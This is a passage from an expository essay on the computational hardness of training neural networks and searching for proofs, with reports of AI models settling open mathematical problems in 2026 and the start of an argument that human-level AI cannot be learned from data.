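A node in a simple neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest considered a network with n on/off inputs, two hidden nodes that receive all the inputs, and an output node that receives only the results of the two hidden nodes. They proved that, given a list of inputs and the desired output for each, deciding whether any weights and thresholds get every example right is NP-complete.

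The reduction starts from a problem called Set-Splitting. Given some items and some groups of those items, the task is to divide the items into two teams so that no group lies entirely within one team. For example, the items might be 1, 2 and 3, and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes an input to the network. The network must output 0 when exactly one item is on, and 1 when no items are on or the items that are on form one of the groups.

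One valid split puts items 1 and 3 in one team and item 2 in the other, which gives weights that work. The first hidden node uses a weight of −1 for items 1 and 3 and a weight of 3 for item 2. The second uses a weight of 3 for items 1 and 3 and a weight of −1 for item 2. Each hidden node outputs 1 when its total is above −½, and the output node outputs 1 only if both hidden nodes do.

| Input | Desired output | Total at first hidden node | Total at second hidden node |
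|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 010 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 001 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The translation also works in reverse. Suppose a hidden node outputs 1 for 000 but 0 for item 1 alone and for item 2 alone. Each item lowers the total below the threshold, and both together lower it further, so the node also outputs 0 for the group {1, 2}. That group needs a 1, so in a network that gets every example right, no hidden node can output 0 for every member of a group taken alone. Sorting the items by which node outputs 0 for them therefore gives a valid split.

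This argument assumes that the output node requires both hidden nodes to output 1. To force this, Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples. On the new inputs, the network must output 1 for 000, 101 and 011, and 0 for 100, 010, 001 and 111. These are corners of a cube, and the midpoint between any two corners that need a 1 is also the midpoint between two that need a 0. A single hidden node therefore cannot separate any two of the corners that need a 1 from all four that need a 0, and the only arrangement left for two hidden nodes is one where the output node requires both to output 1.

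### Why the theorem did not stop deep learning

If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that trains this network correctly on every data set. The proof fixes the network before the data are chosen, and it relies on data sets that can encode any Set-Splitting puzzle. Engineers can choose a different network, and photographs and sentences do not encode such puzzles.

Blum and Rivest noted that changing the network might make training easy. In their example, the output node instead computes whether the two hidden nodes disagree. They found that training this network is still NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But the hidden nodes agree exactly when two weighted sums, measured from their thresholds, have the same sign, and so a positive product. This product is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. So if we add these pairwise products as inputs,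 a single node can fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

Making the network larger also helps. With enough hidden nodes, we can assign one to each example that needs a 0 and choose the node's weights so that it outputs 0 for that input and 1 for every other. If the output node outputs 1 only when every hidden node does, the network fits the data perfectly without any search. Blum and Rivest report that training stays NP-complete for some networks with as many as n² hidden nodes, but this result can only apply when there are more examples than hidden nodes. Modern networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, which researchers call overparameterisation.

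A network that fits its training data can still fail on new inputs. The one we just built memorises its examples and outputs 1 for everything else. Trained networks usually do much better on new data, so network size cannot fully explain their performance. Training must also find a regularity in the data, and whether it succeeds depends on the training method.

### Gradient descent and very wide networks

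Nearly all training uses gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Starting from random weights, the program repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss were (w − 3)² for a single weight w, the gradient at w = 0 would be −6. With a step size of 0.1, the first step would move w to 0.6, and later steps would bring it close to 3. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Modern networks replace the all-or-nothing threshold with functions that change gradually, because with a threshold the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

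This method reliably finds the minimum when the loss is shaped like a bowl. The loss of a neural network usually isn't, and guarantees that cover all networks are weak. Mu and Klabjan (2026) proved in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* that the gradient eventually becomes arbitrarily small for networks of any width and depth, on any data, if the nodes use smooth functions. But this can happen at a point where the network still fits the data badly. The guaranteed rate is also slow. For a network with ten layers, halving the bound on the squared gradient takes about a thousand times as many steps.

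Much stronger guarantees exist for extremely wide networks. With enough nodes, the network can fit the data with only a slight change to each weight. Over such small changes, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so the loss is nearly bowl-shaped and gradient descent reaches the bottom. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

However, a network in this regime hardly changes the features it computes from its inputs, so it relies on the random ones it started with. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, note that any method with fixed features needs around d^D features or examples to learn a target that multiplies together up to D of its d inputs. With 1,000 inputs and products of four, this is about 10¹². Networks of ordinary size can learn some of these targets with far fewer by changing their features during training.

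Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, object that the standard simplified models leave out the hard cases. They studied tree tensor networks, which are related to the matrix product states that physicists use and can represent functions that gradient descent provably cannot learn in polynomially many steps. They proved that the loss of such a model still has no bad local minima, where every small change makes things worse, apart from points whose weights are larger than necessary.

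The obstacle to training can be a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. For one hard target with n inputs, the loss near a half-learned solution changes only in proportion to the distance moved, raised to a power of at least n/2. With 100 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 0.1⁵⁰, far too little for a program to detect. Furman and colleagues checked their two main theorems in Lean, but they have not shown that saddle points cause the difficulty in ordinary networks.

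### Targets that a network can learn in steps

Theorists have also looked for properties of the target that make training fast. Abbe and colleagues compared two functions of four relevant inputs, hidden among d inputs that are each +1 or −1 at random:

- a staircase, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- its last term alone, z₁z₂z₃z₄

The staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and the single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ depend on the same four inputs. If there are d inputs in total, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learns the staircase in about d steps, while the single product should take about d³. For 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants, that is a thousand steps compared with a billion.

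The staircase is easier because the gradient immediately shows that z₁ matters. Once the network has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ stand out in the same way, and so on. With the single product, no input on its own helps predict the output. The network has to find all four together, from a signal that is initially only about d^(−3/2) for d inputs, or 0.00003 for 1,000 inputs.

Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a target as the largest number of new inputs the network must find at once if it learns the terms in the best order. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. They conjecture that SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps for a target with leap L, or about d steps when L is 1. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the terms of the target added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs in turn. The error fell suddenly several times, with long plateaus in between, as the conjecture predicts.

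The conjecture is much broader than the proofs, which cover only a particular family of targets, inputs with a bell-curve distribution, and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), proved that leap 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to d, but only when few of the inputs are relevant. Researchers often suggest that images and language have a similar hierarchy, in which simple features lead to complex ones, but this is also a conjecture.

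More is known about when SGD must be slow. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proved lower bounds for ordinary SGD, whereas earlier proofs added artificial noise or changed the algorithm. The results also cover deep networks, under some conditions on the gradients. If the lowest-order term of the target has degree k, SGD needs at least about d^(k−1) examples for a broad set of networks, because the useful part of each gradient is so small compared with the random part that the weights move almost at random.

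### Sparse parities

The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ is a sparse parity, the standard hard target for gradient descent. In 0/1 notation, the inputs are random strings of n bits, and the label indicates whether k particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The learner knows n and k but not which bits matter. There are 19,600 possible sets of 3 relevant bits out of 50, and about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10 out of 1,000.

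The examples are enough to identify the right set, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data. A wrong set predicts each label correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 100 examples of the larger problem, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is about 0.0000002. An ordinary program can also find the right set easily by treating each example as a linear equation and solving the system with Gaussian elimination.

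Gradient descent uses averages over many examples rather than working with individual equations in this way, and for parities these averages contain almost no information about which bits are relevant. Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3. The parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 matches the label exactly half the time, as does the parity of three irrelevant bits, so getting two of the three bits right gives no sign of progress.

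In the 1990s Michael Kearns made this precise with the statistical query model. The learner asks for the average of some quantity over all examples instead of seeing individual ones, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a query can be noticeably correlated with at most about 1/τ² parities. If the hidden set's parity is not among them, the answer can be the same whichever of the remaining sets is hidden. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query eliminates at most 10,000 sets, so the larger problem needs at least about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ queries. The smaller one might need only two, so this bound matters only for large problems.

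The lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only algorithms that work through such queries. Gradient descent fits the model if it averages over many examples and computes each gradient with limited precision, but SGD on one example at a time does not quite fit. Barzilai and Shamir note that SGD can learn parities in polynomial time on a highly artificial network that other researchers designed for this purpose. Experimental results on standard networks are consistent with the bound.

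### Parities with noise

Gaussian elimination stops working if some of the labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 20 equations is correct only about 50.6% of the time. Learning parity with noise is the problem of finding the relevant bits despite these errors. The best known general algorithm for it takes somewhat less than exponential time.

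Learning a sparse parity from noisy data by trying every set of k bits out of n takes about n^k steps. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm reduces the exponent below a fixed fraction of k. According to *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, earlier methods needed at least as many steps as there are sets of k/2 bits, which is about 8 × 10¹² when k is 10 and n is 1,000. The same paper gives a faster method for low noise levels.

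Cryptographers have built codes on the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard on average. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central open question whether this assumption can be based on worst-case hardness.

### Gradient descent near the limit

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to the statistical query limit. The experiments used 15 network designs, from single nodes to standard two-layer networks, on parity problems with n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. At the best step size, every design learned every one of these parities within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Some networks also learned parities of 3 bits out of 50. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional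 to k, consistent with the limit.

For most of a run, the network did no better than guessing, and then its error suddenly fell to zero. The evidence is against this being a random search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks like one. In a million runs, none finished much faster than usual, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed almost at once. The length of a run also depended mainly on the starting weights, and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

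Barak and colleagues found that the network makes steady progress that isn't visible in its error. At the start, the average gradient is slightly larger for the weights attached to relevant bits. In a simplified case with k relevant bits out of n, the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constants, this is 2,500 examples for 3 relevant bits out of 50, but 10²⁷ for 10 out of 1,000. Training gradually amplifies the difference until the network can use the right bits.

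These experiments cover only small cases, the largest with 27,405 possible sets. On larger problems, the number of steps began to grow faster than the early pattern suggested. Widening the network brought diminishing returns, so it does not avoid the limit. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) also converts the query bound into a minimum effective width at the start of training. Below that width, different hidden parities can produce the same zero gradient, which gives a broad class of training methods no information to tell them apart.

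### Functions that no efficient method can learn

The query bound leaves open whether a better method than gradient descent could learn whatever a network can compute. Results from cryptography show that no efficient method can, if one-way functions exist. Any one-way function can be used to build a family of pseudorandom functions. A short secret key picks out one function in the family, and anyone with the key can compute that function quickly. An efficient program without the key cannot tell the function's outputs from random bits.

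Suppose an efficient method could learn pseudorandom functions from examples and predict new outputs better than chance. We could then use it to distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one, whose outputs nothing can predict better than chance. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such method exists. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) emphasizes that the argument makes no assumption about how the learner represents what it has learned. A larger network or a different encoding therefore doesn't help here, although it did with Blum and Rivest's problem. The functions are also hard to learn for a typical key, not just in rare worst cases.

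Networks of modest size can compute pseudorandom functions, so there are some small networks whose behaviour nobody can efficiently learn from their inputs and outputs. Cryptographers design these functions to have no regularity that a learner could exploit. The theorem gives no direct reason to think that language or human behaviour also lacks such regularity, although some researchers have tried to prove that human behaviour is unlearnable.

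### Training on intermediate steps

The hardness results for parities and pseudorandom functions assume that each example contains only an input and a final answer. If the examples also show how to reach the answer, the task can become easy. For a parity of 10 bits out of 1,000, suppose each example gives the running result after each relevant bit. The learner can then find the bits one at a time, with at most 1,000 candidates for each. It has to test at most 10,000 candidates in total, instead of searching 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10 bits.

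Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a simplified one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. They broke the parity into a tree of two-bit parities and proved that the transformer can learn it in a single gradient step when the training data includes the correct result at every branch. No method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients can learn the parity in polynomially many steps from final answers alone. Giving only part of the solution also helps, because revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity, which takes about d examples to learn instead of d² (*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, 2025).

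Experiments show the same contrast. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on final answers stayed at about 50% accuracy on parities of 16 to 64 bits, even after 120,000 training steps in one test. Transformers that wrote out intermediate results reached 100% at every length from 8 to 256 bits, and fell back to about 50% when the researchers erased those results. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) found that transformers learned parities in fewer training steps when all the examples worked through the relevant bits in the same order.

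A network may not need to keep writing out intermediate steps once it has learned them. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer ends up computing a sparse parity directly if the intermediate results are removed from its training data one at a time. Learning to do this from final answers alone is computationally hard. In the paper's experiments on related counting tasks, networks that had stopped writing out the steps did worse on inputs unlike their training data.

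*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) proves the most general result, which is that a single threshold node can carry out any polynomial-time computation if it runs repeatedly and appends each output to its input. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn these nodes from final answers alone. If every output is recorded, each step gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming can find such weights in polynomial time. Even a pseudorandom function is therefore easy to learn from a full record of its computation.

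Magen and colleagues also tested a version of this on images. They recorded the internal values of a network that classified small pictures with 72.2% accuracy, then trained a single repeated node on 4,000 of these records. Training took about five minutes, and the result matched the original network on 99.5% of test pictures.

The theorem requires records that contain every intermediate value, in the construction's order and format. People skip steps and vary the format when they write out solutions, so the theorem does not cover training on those solutions. Another network can generate more uniform records, but only if it can already do the task.

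## Finding mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is also a record of intermediate steps, and a computer can quickly check one written in Lean. Finding a proof is much harder, and theorems going back to the 1930s show that no program can always tell whether a statement has one. Yet in 2026 AI models settled many of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

### How hard proof search can be

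A formal proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and applies fixed rules of logic. A program can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. If a statement has a proof, the program eventually finds it; otherwise, it runs forever. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. The same is true of any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, such as the standard axioms of mathematics. These results hold whether or not P equals NP.

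Limiting the length of proofs makes the problem solvable, because there are only finitely many to try. But with 50 different symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, if n counts towards the size of the input. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proof of n symbols in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because we can translate any SAT formula into the statement that the formula has a solution. For the four-clause formula in the first section, a short proof gives the values x true, y false, z false and checks each clause. If a formula has no solution, a consistent theory cannot prove that it has one.

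Even some very weak theories are hard to decide. Presburger arithmetic covers whole numbers with addition but no general multiplication, and an algorithm can determine whether any statement in it is true. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c above 0, any such algorithm takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for every sufficiently large n. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take more than 2^1024 steps.

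### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956, long before anyone had defined NP, Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann about searching for proofs. Gödel imagined a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of length n. He asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n, for the best possible machine and the hardest formulas.

Gödel wrote to von Neumann that if the number of steps needed to search for a proof of at most n symbols grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. With n² steps, at a billion steps per second, the machine could rule out every proof of up to a million symbols in about 17 minutes. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite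 possible. Because deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, his machine can exist only if P = NP. Nobody has found a reply from von Neumann, who died in February 1957, and complexity theorists learned of the letter only in the 1980s.

### Dean and Naibo's argument

In 1974 Rabin used the result on Presburger arithmetic to argue that theorem-proving programs would often fail even on short statements. Two philosophers, Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, updated his argument. It has three premises:

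- Settling open questions is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of the general provability problem accurately measures how difficult this is.
- That complexity is very high.
- No computer that people can build and use can decide arbitrary instances of a problem that complex.

They concluded that AI would not make settling open questions substantially easier.

Dean and Naibo tested this against three cases where computers had answered open questions. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins problem, which asks whether three short axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. EQP tried about 2.6 million rewritings over eight days and found a 13-line derivation. In 2016 a SAT solver showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour, but that the numbers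 up to 7,825 cannot. The proof took up more than 200 terabytes.

The third case was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote short programs. The task was to find a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three evenly spaced in a line. After about 2.5 million rounds, it had found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

In each case, Dean and Naibo argued, the computer used a refined form of brute force, generating candidates and testing them. Each question could also be settled by one finite object, such as a derivation or a set of points. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is instead equivalent to a statement that every whole number has a certain property. A search could refute it by finding one exception, but could never prove it by checking numbers one at a time. Dean and Naibo suspected that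 a computer solution to a problem of this rank, if one ever came, might be a long way off.

### The record of 2026

The first prominent result of the year was about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and he conjectured that nothing could do much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

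The model had no special training for mathematics. Erdős's grid relies on numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems that have more symmetries. Number theorists already knew the tools the model used, but the connection with this problem surprised them.

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results on long-standing problems. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000.

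OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 papers on 372 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or advanced about 9% of them. Of the 372, OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved (about 6% of all those attempted) and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

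Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

### Were these the easy problems?

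About nine in ten of the October attempts failed, so perhaps the model solved only the easy problems. Some famous problems were easier than people thought, including the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network where removing a single link never separates two connected parts, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it, and the mathematician Noga Alon was surprised that the proof was short. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the proof mostly combined methods people had already tried. The prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents, to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved.

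Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to find more "easy" solutions to supposedly hard problems. A problem's reputation for being hard may therefore partly reflect how few people have tried to solve it recently.

Experts can also misjudge the difficulty of a problem that many people have worked on for decades. After OpenAI proved its lower bound for matrix multiplication in November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

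But calling a problem "easy" explains a model's success only if we measure ease some other way, and fame is one measure we can check. Leech and colleagues report that the October results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. The success rate was at least 18% on those problems and at most about 8% on the rest. The model did better on famous problems, possibly because they have a larger literature to build on. The ranking is rough and some of the 90 solutions may be partial, but AI doesn't seem to have solved only obscure, neglected problems.

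Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, had hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult ones. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the status of 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of them years earlier. The unit distance problem, one of Erdős's favourites, was surely one of the difficult ones.

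Failure rates also go out of date quickly. In an August comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, a writer guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried, and said it had failed on the Millennium problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a $1 million prize for each. By 20 November, AI had helped settle two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

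The same comment reported a score of 3 out of 50 on a benchmark of open problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It excluded one solution because the human authors said they could not separate their reasoning from the model's. Success rates therefore depend on how one treats collaboration and which problems one includes.

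### Do important theorems have findable proofs?

The record could also mean that the theorems people care about usually have proofs short enough to find. A proof that counts as short in complexity theory can still be long for a human reader. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages, or perhaps half a million characters. The 2016 proof about colouring whole numbers is hundreds of millions of times as long.

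Some of the proofs also combined familiar techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He found the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered extremely different. If a few dozen such tricks cover much of mathematics, a program that knows them all has far fewer combinations to try than one that works symbol by symbol.

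Other proofs are harder to explain this way. Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who said the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a "completely new bizarre code" through a strange recursive construction. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

Two companies sometimes found a proof at almost the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, though OpenAI's had a slightly weaker bound. This suggests that any sufficiently strong model could have found the proof, but OpenAI may also have learned where to look from a rival's announcement.

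Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate endless open problems, such as working out a digit of π at some absurdly distant position. Most of them teach nothing, because they are too easy or impossible with known techniques. Mathematicians work on the few that seem likely to lead to new insights, and Tao worries that AI is using up the supply. These problems are not representative of all mathematical statements, so a high success rate on them is possible even if proof search is hopeless in general.

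This reading fits the solved problems well, but the unsolved ones can't confirm or refute it. A problem that a model failed to solve in three hours may have a short proof that the model missed, only very long proofs, or no proof at all. Today's models can't distinguish the first case from the other two, as Gödel's machine could.

### How the argument fared

Dean and Naibo had acknowledged that a computer settling a long-standing question would bear directly on their argument. Their list of high-profile problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which has the logical form they expected to be hard to automate. The results of 2026 were also mostly general proofs, so AI did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up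 about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Brute force does not describe the work well either. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is far too few to work through every possible proof of even a few lines.

The theorems behind the argument still hold, but its first premise, that the complexity of the general problem measures how difficult open questions are in practice, is weak. The general problem includes every statement one can write in the language, and mathematicians ask about very few of them. Industrial SAT formulas are likewise a small, atypical subset of all SAT formulas. Human mathematicians have also proved theorems even though undecidability applies to them too.

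Dean and Naibo concluded that AI would not substantially ease one of the central goals of mathematics. That is hard to maintain after 2026, even though no AI decides arbitrary statements and most attempts on open problems still fail. They saw that their argument might fail if the questions mathematicians naturally ask are easier than typical ones, and they called for a theory of "natural case complexity" that would weight statements by how likely people are to find them important. They knew of no systematic attempt to develop one. Such a theory would have to explain why so many famous conjectures were settled within a few months.

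### Optiland

Lance Fortnow had been more optimistic in a 2022 article, arguing that the world was heading towards "Optiland", where people get most of the benefits of P = NP while codes stay secure. Finding proofs would be one of those benefits. When the Millennium prizes were announced, he and his colleagues joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth $7 million, because one could use it to solve the other six.

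In 2022, machine learning still failed at simple arithmetic, such as adding up many numbers. His "dream task" was for an AI to take one of his papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them, which he thought was a long way off. In a post on Computational Complexity on 4 November 2026, he wrote that he had failed to imagine that models would find the proofs themselves within five years. A month earlier, he had noticed that a new paper on pseudorandom generators could answer a question he had wondered about in the 1990s. Working out the details would have taken him a long time, so he had Claude do it.

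Fortnow now says that people are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes. This claim goes further than the mathematical results alone support. In October Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected their ideas to lead to some eventually. One result lowers the time for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, from n log n to n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, this saves less than a trillionth of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Fortnow's claim depends more on SAT solvers and machine learning, which already handle many practical problems without any guarantee.

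In the same November post, Fortnow predicted that settling P versus NP would require new techniques that AI would not come up with on its own. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared less than three weeks later. Aaronson describes the problem as one that theorists had seen as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and Fortnow called its solution the most important complexity result of the year so far. The proofs don't refute Fortnow's prediction, because they leave P versus NP open, but they show that AI can prove the same type of statement as P ≠ NP, namely that every method of a broad kind must fail.

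Optiland also needs codes to stay secure, and AI that is good at mathematics could threaten them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Math*, Anthropic announced around the start of December that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, the codes meant to withstand quantum computers. These codes rely on particular problems being hard on average. A flaw in one family of codes would not rule out one-way functions, so cryptographers could move to another family. But they would have less reason to trust that a problem is hard just because mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades.

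## The claim that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Dean and Naibo argued that the difficulty of proof search in general limits what AI can do in mathematics. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, have made a similar argument about human-level AI as a whole. Their paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) presents a proof that creating a system with human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They were responding to AI companies that called such a system inevitable and close.

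They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that thinks like a person could exist in principle. But they claim that nobody can find one in a feasible amount of time. They use "human-level" to mean as general as people are. A person can, for example, play chess, work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the episode in a novel.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

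Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her examples are perfect, whereas real engineers mostly use text and images from the Internet, with errors and missing context. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and she knows that a program good enough for her purpose exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is infeasible even for her, it must be infeasible for real engineers.

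They call her task AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones.
- b is a behaviour, written as a string of some fixed length.
- D is the distribution from which she draws pairs of s and b.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s.
- A is the algorithm she is looking for, and A(s) is what it does in situation s.
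- K is the maximum length of the program that describes A.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat chance.
- δ(n) is the probability with which her method must find such an A.

Given K and a way of sampling from D, she must find, with probability at least δ(n), a program of length at most K for which

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score Dr. Ingenia would get by choosing behaviours at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in any given situation, that score is 1%. The margins δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. With d = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, she would pass if one attempt in a million produced a program that scored 1.0001%.

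Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so any hardness comes from finding the program rather than running it.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof starts from a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance, which they took from a theorem that Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). The input is a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k. The task is to decide which of two descriptions is true, given that one of them is:

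- Perfect: some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.

With n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, no program in the chance case can beat a coin toss by more than about 3 × 10^−10. Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though the gap between them is nearly as large as possible.

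Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it. There are two possible behaviours, so random choice scores 1/2. Set K equal to k.
2. Run her method many times, drawing new examples for each run.
3. Test every program it produces on further examples and count the correct answers.
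4. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats 1/2, and "chance" if none does.

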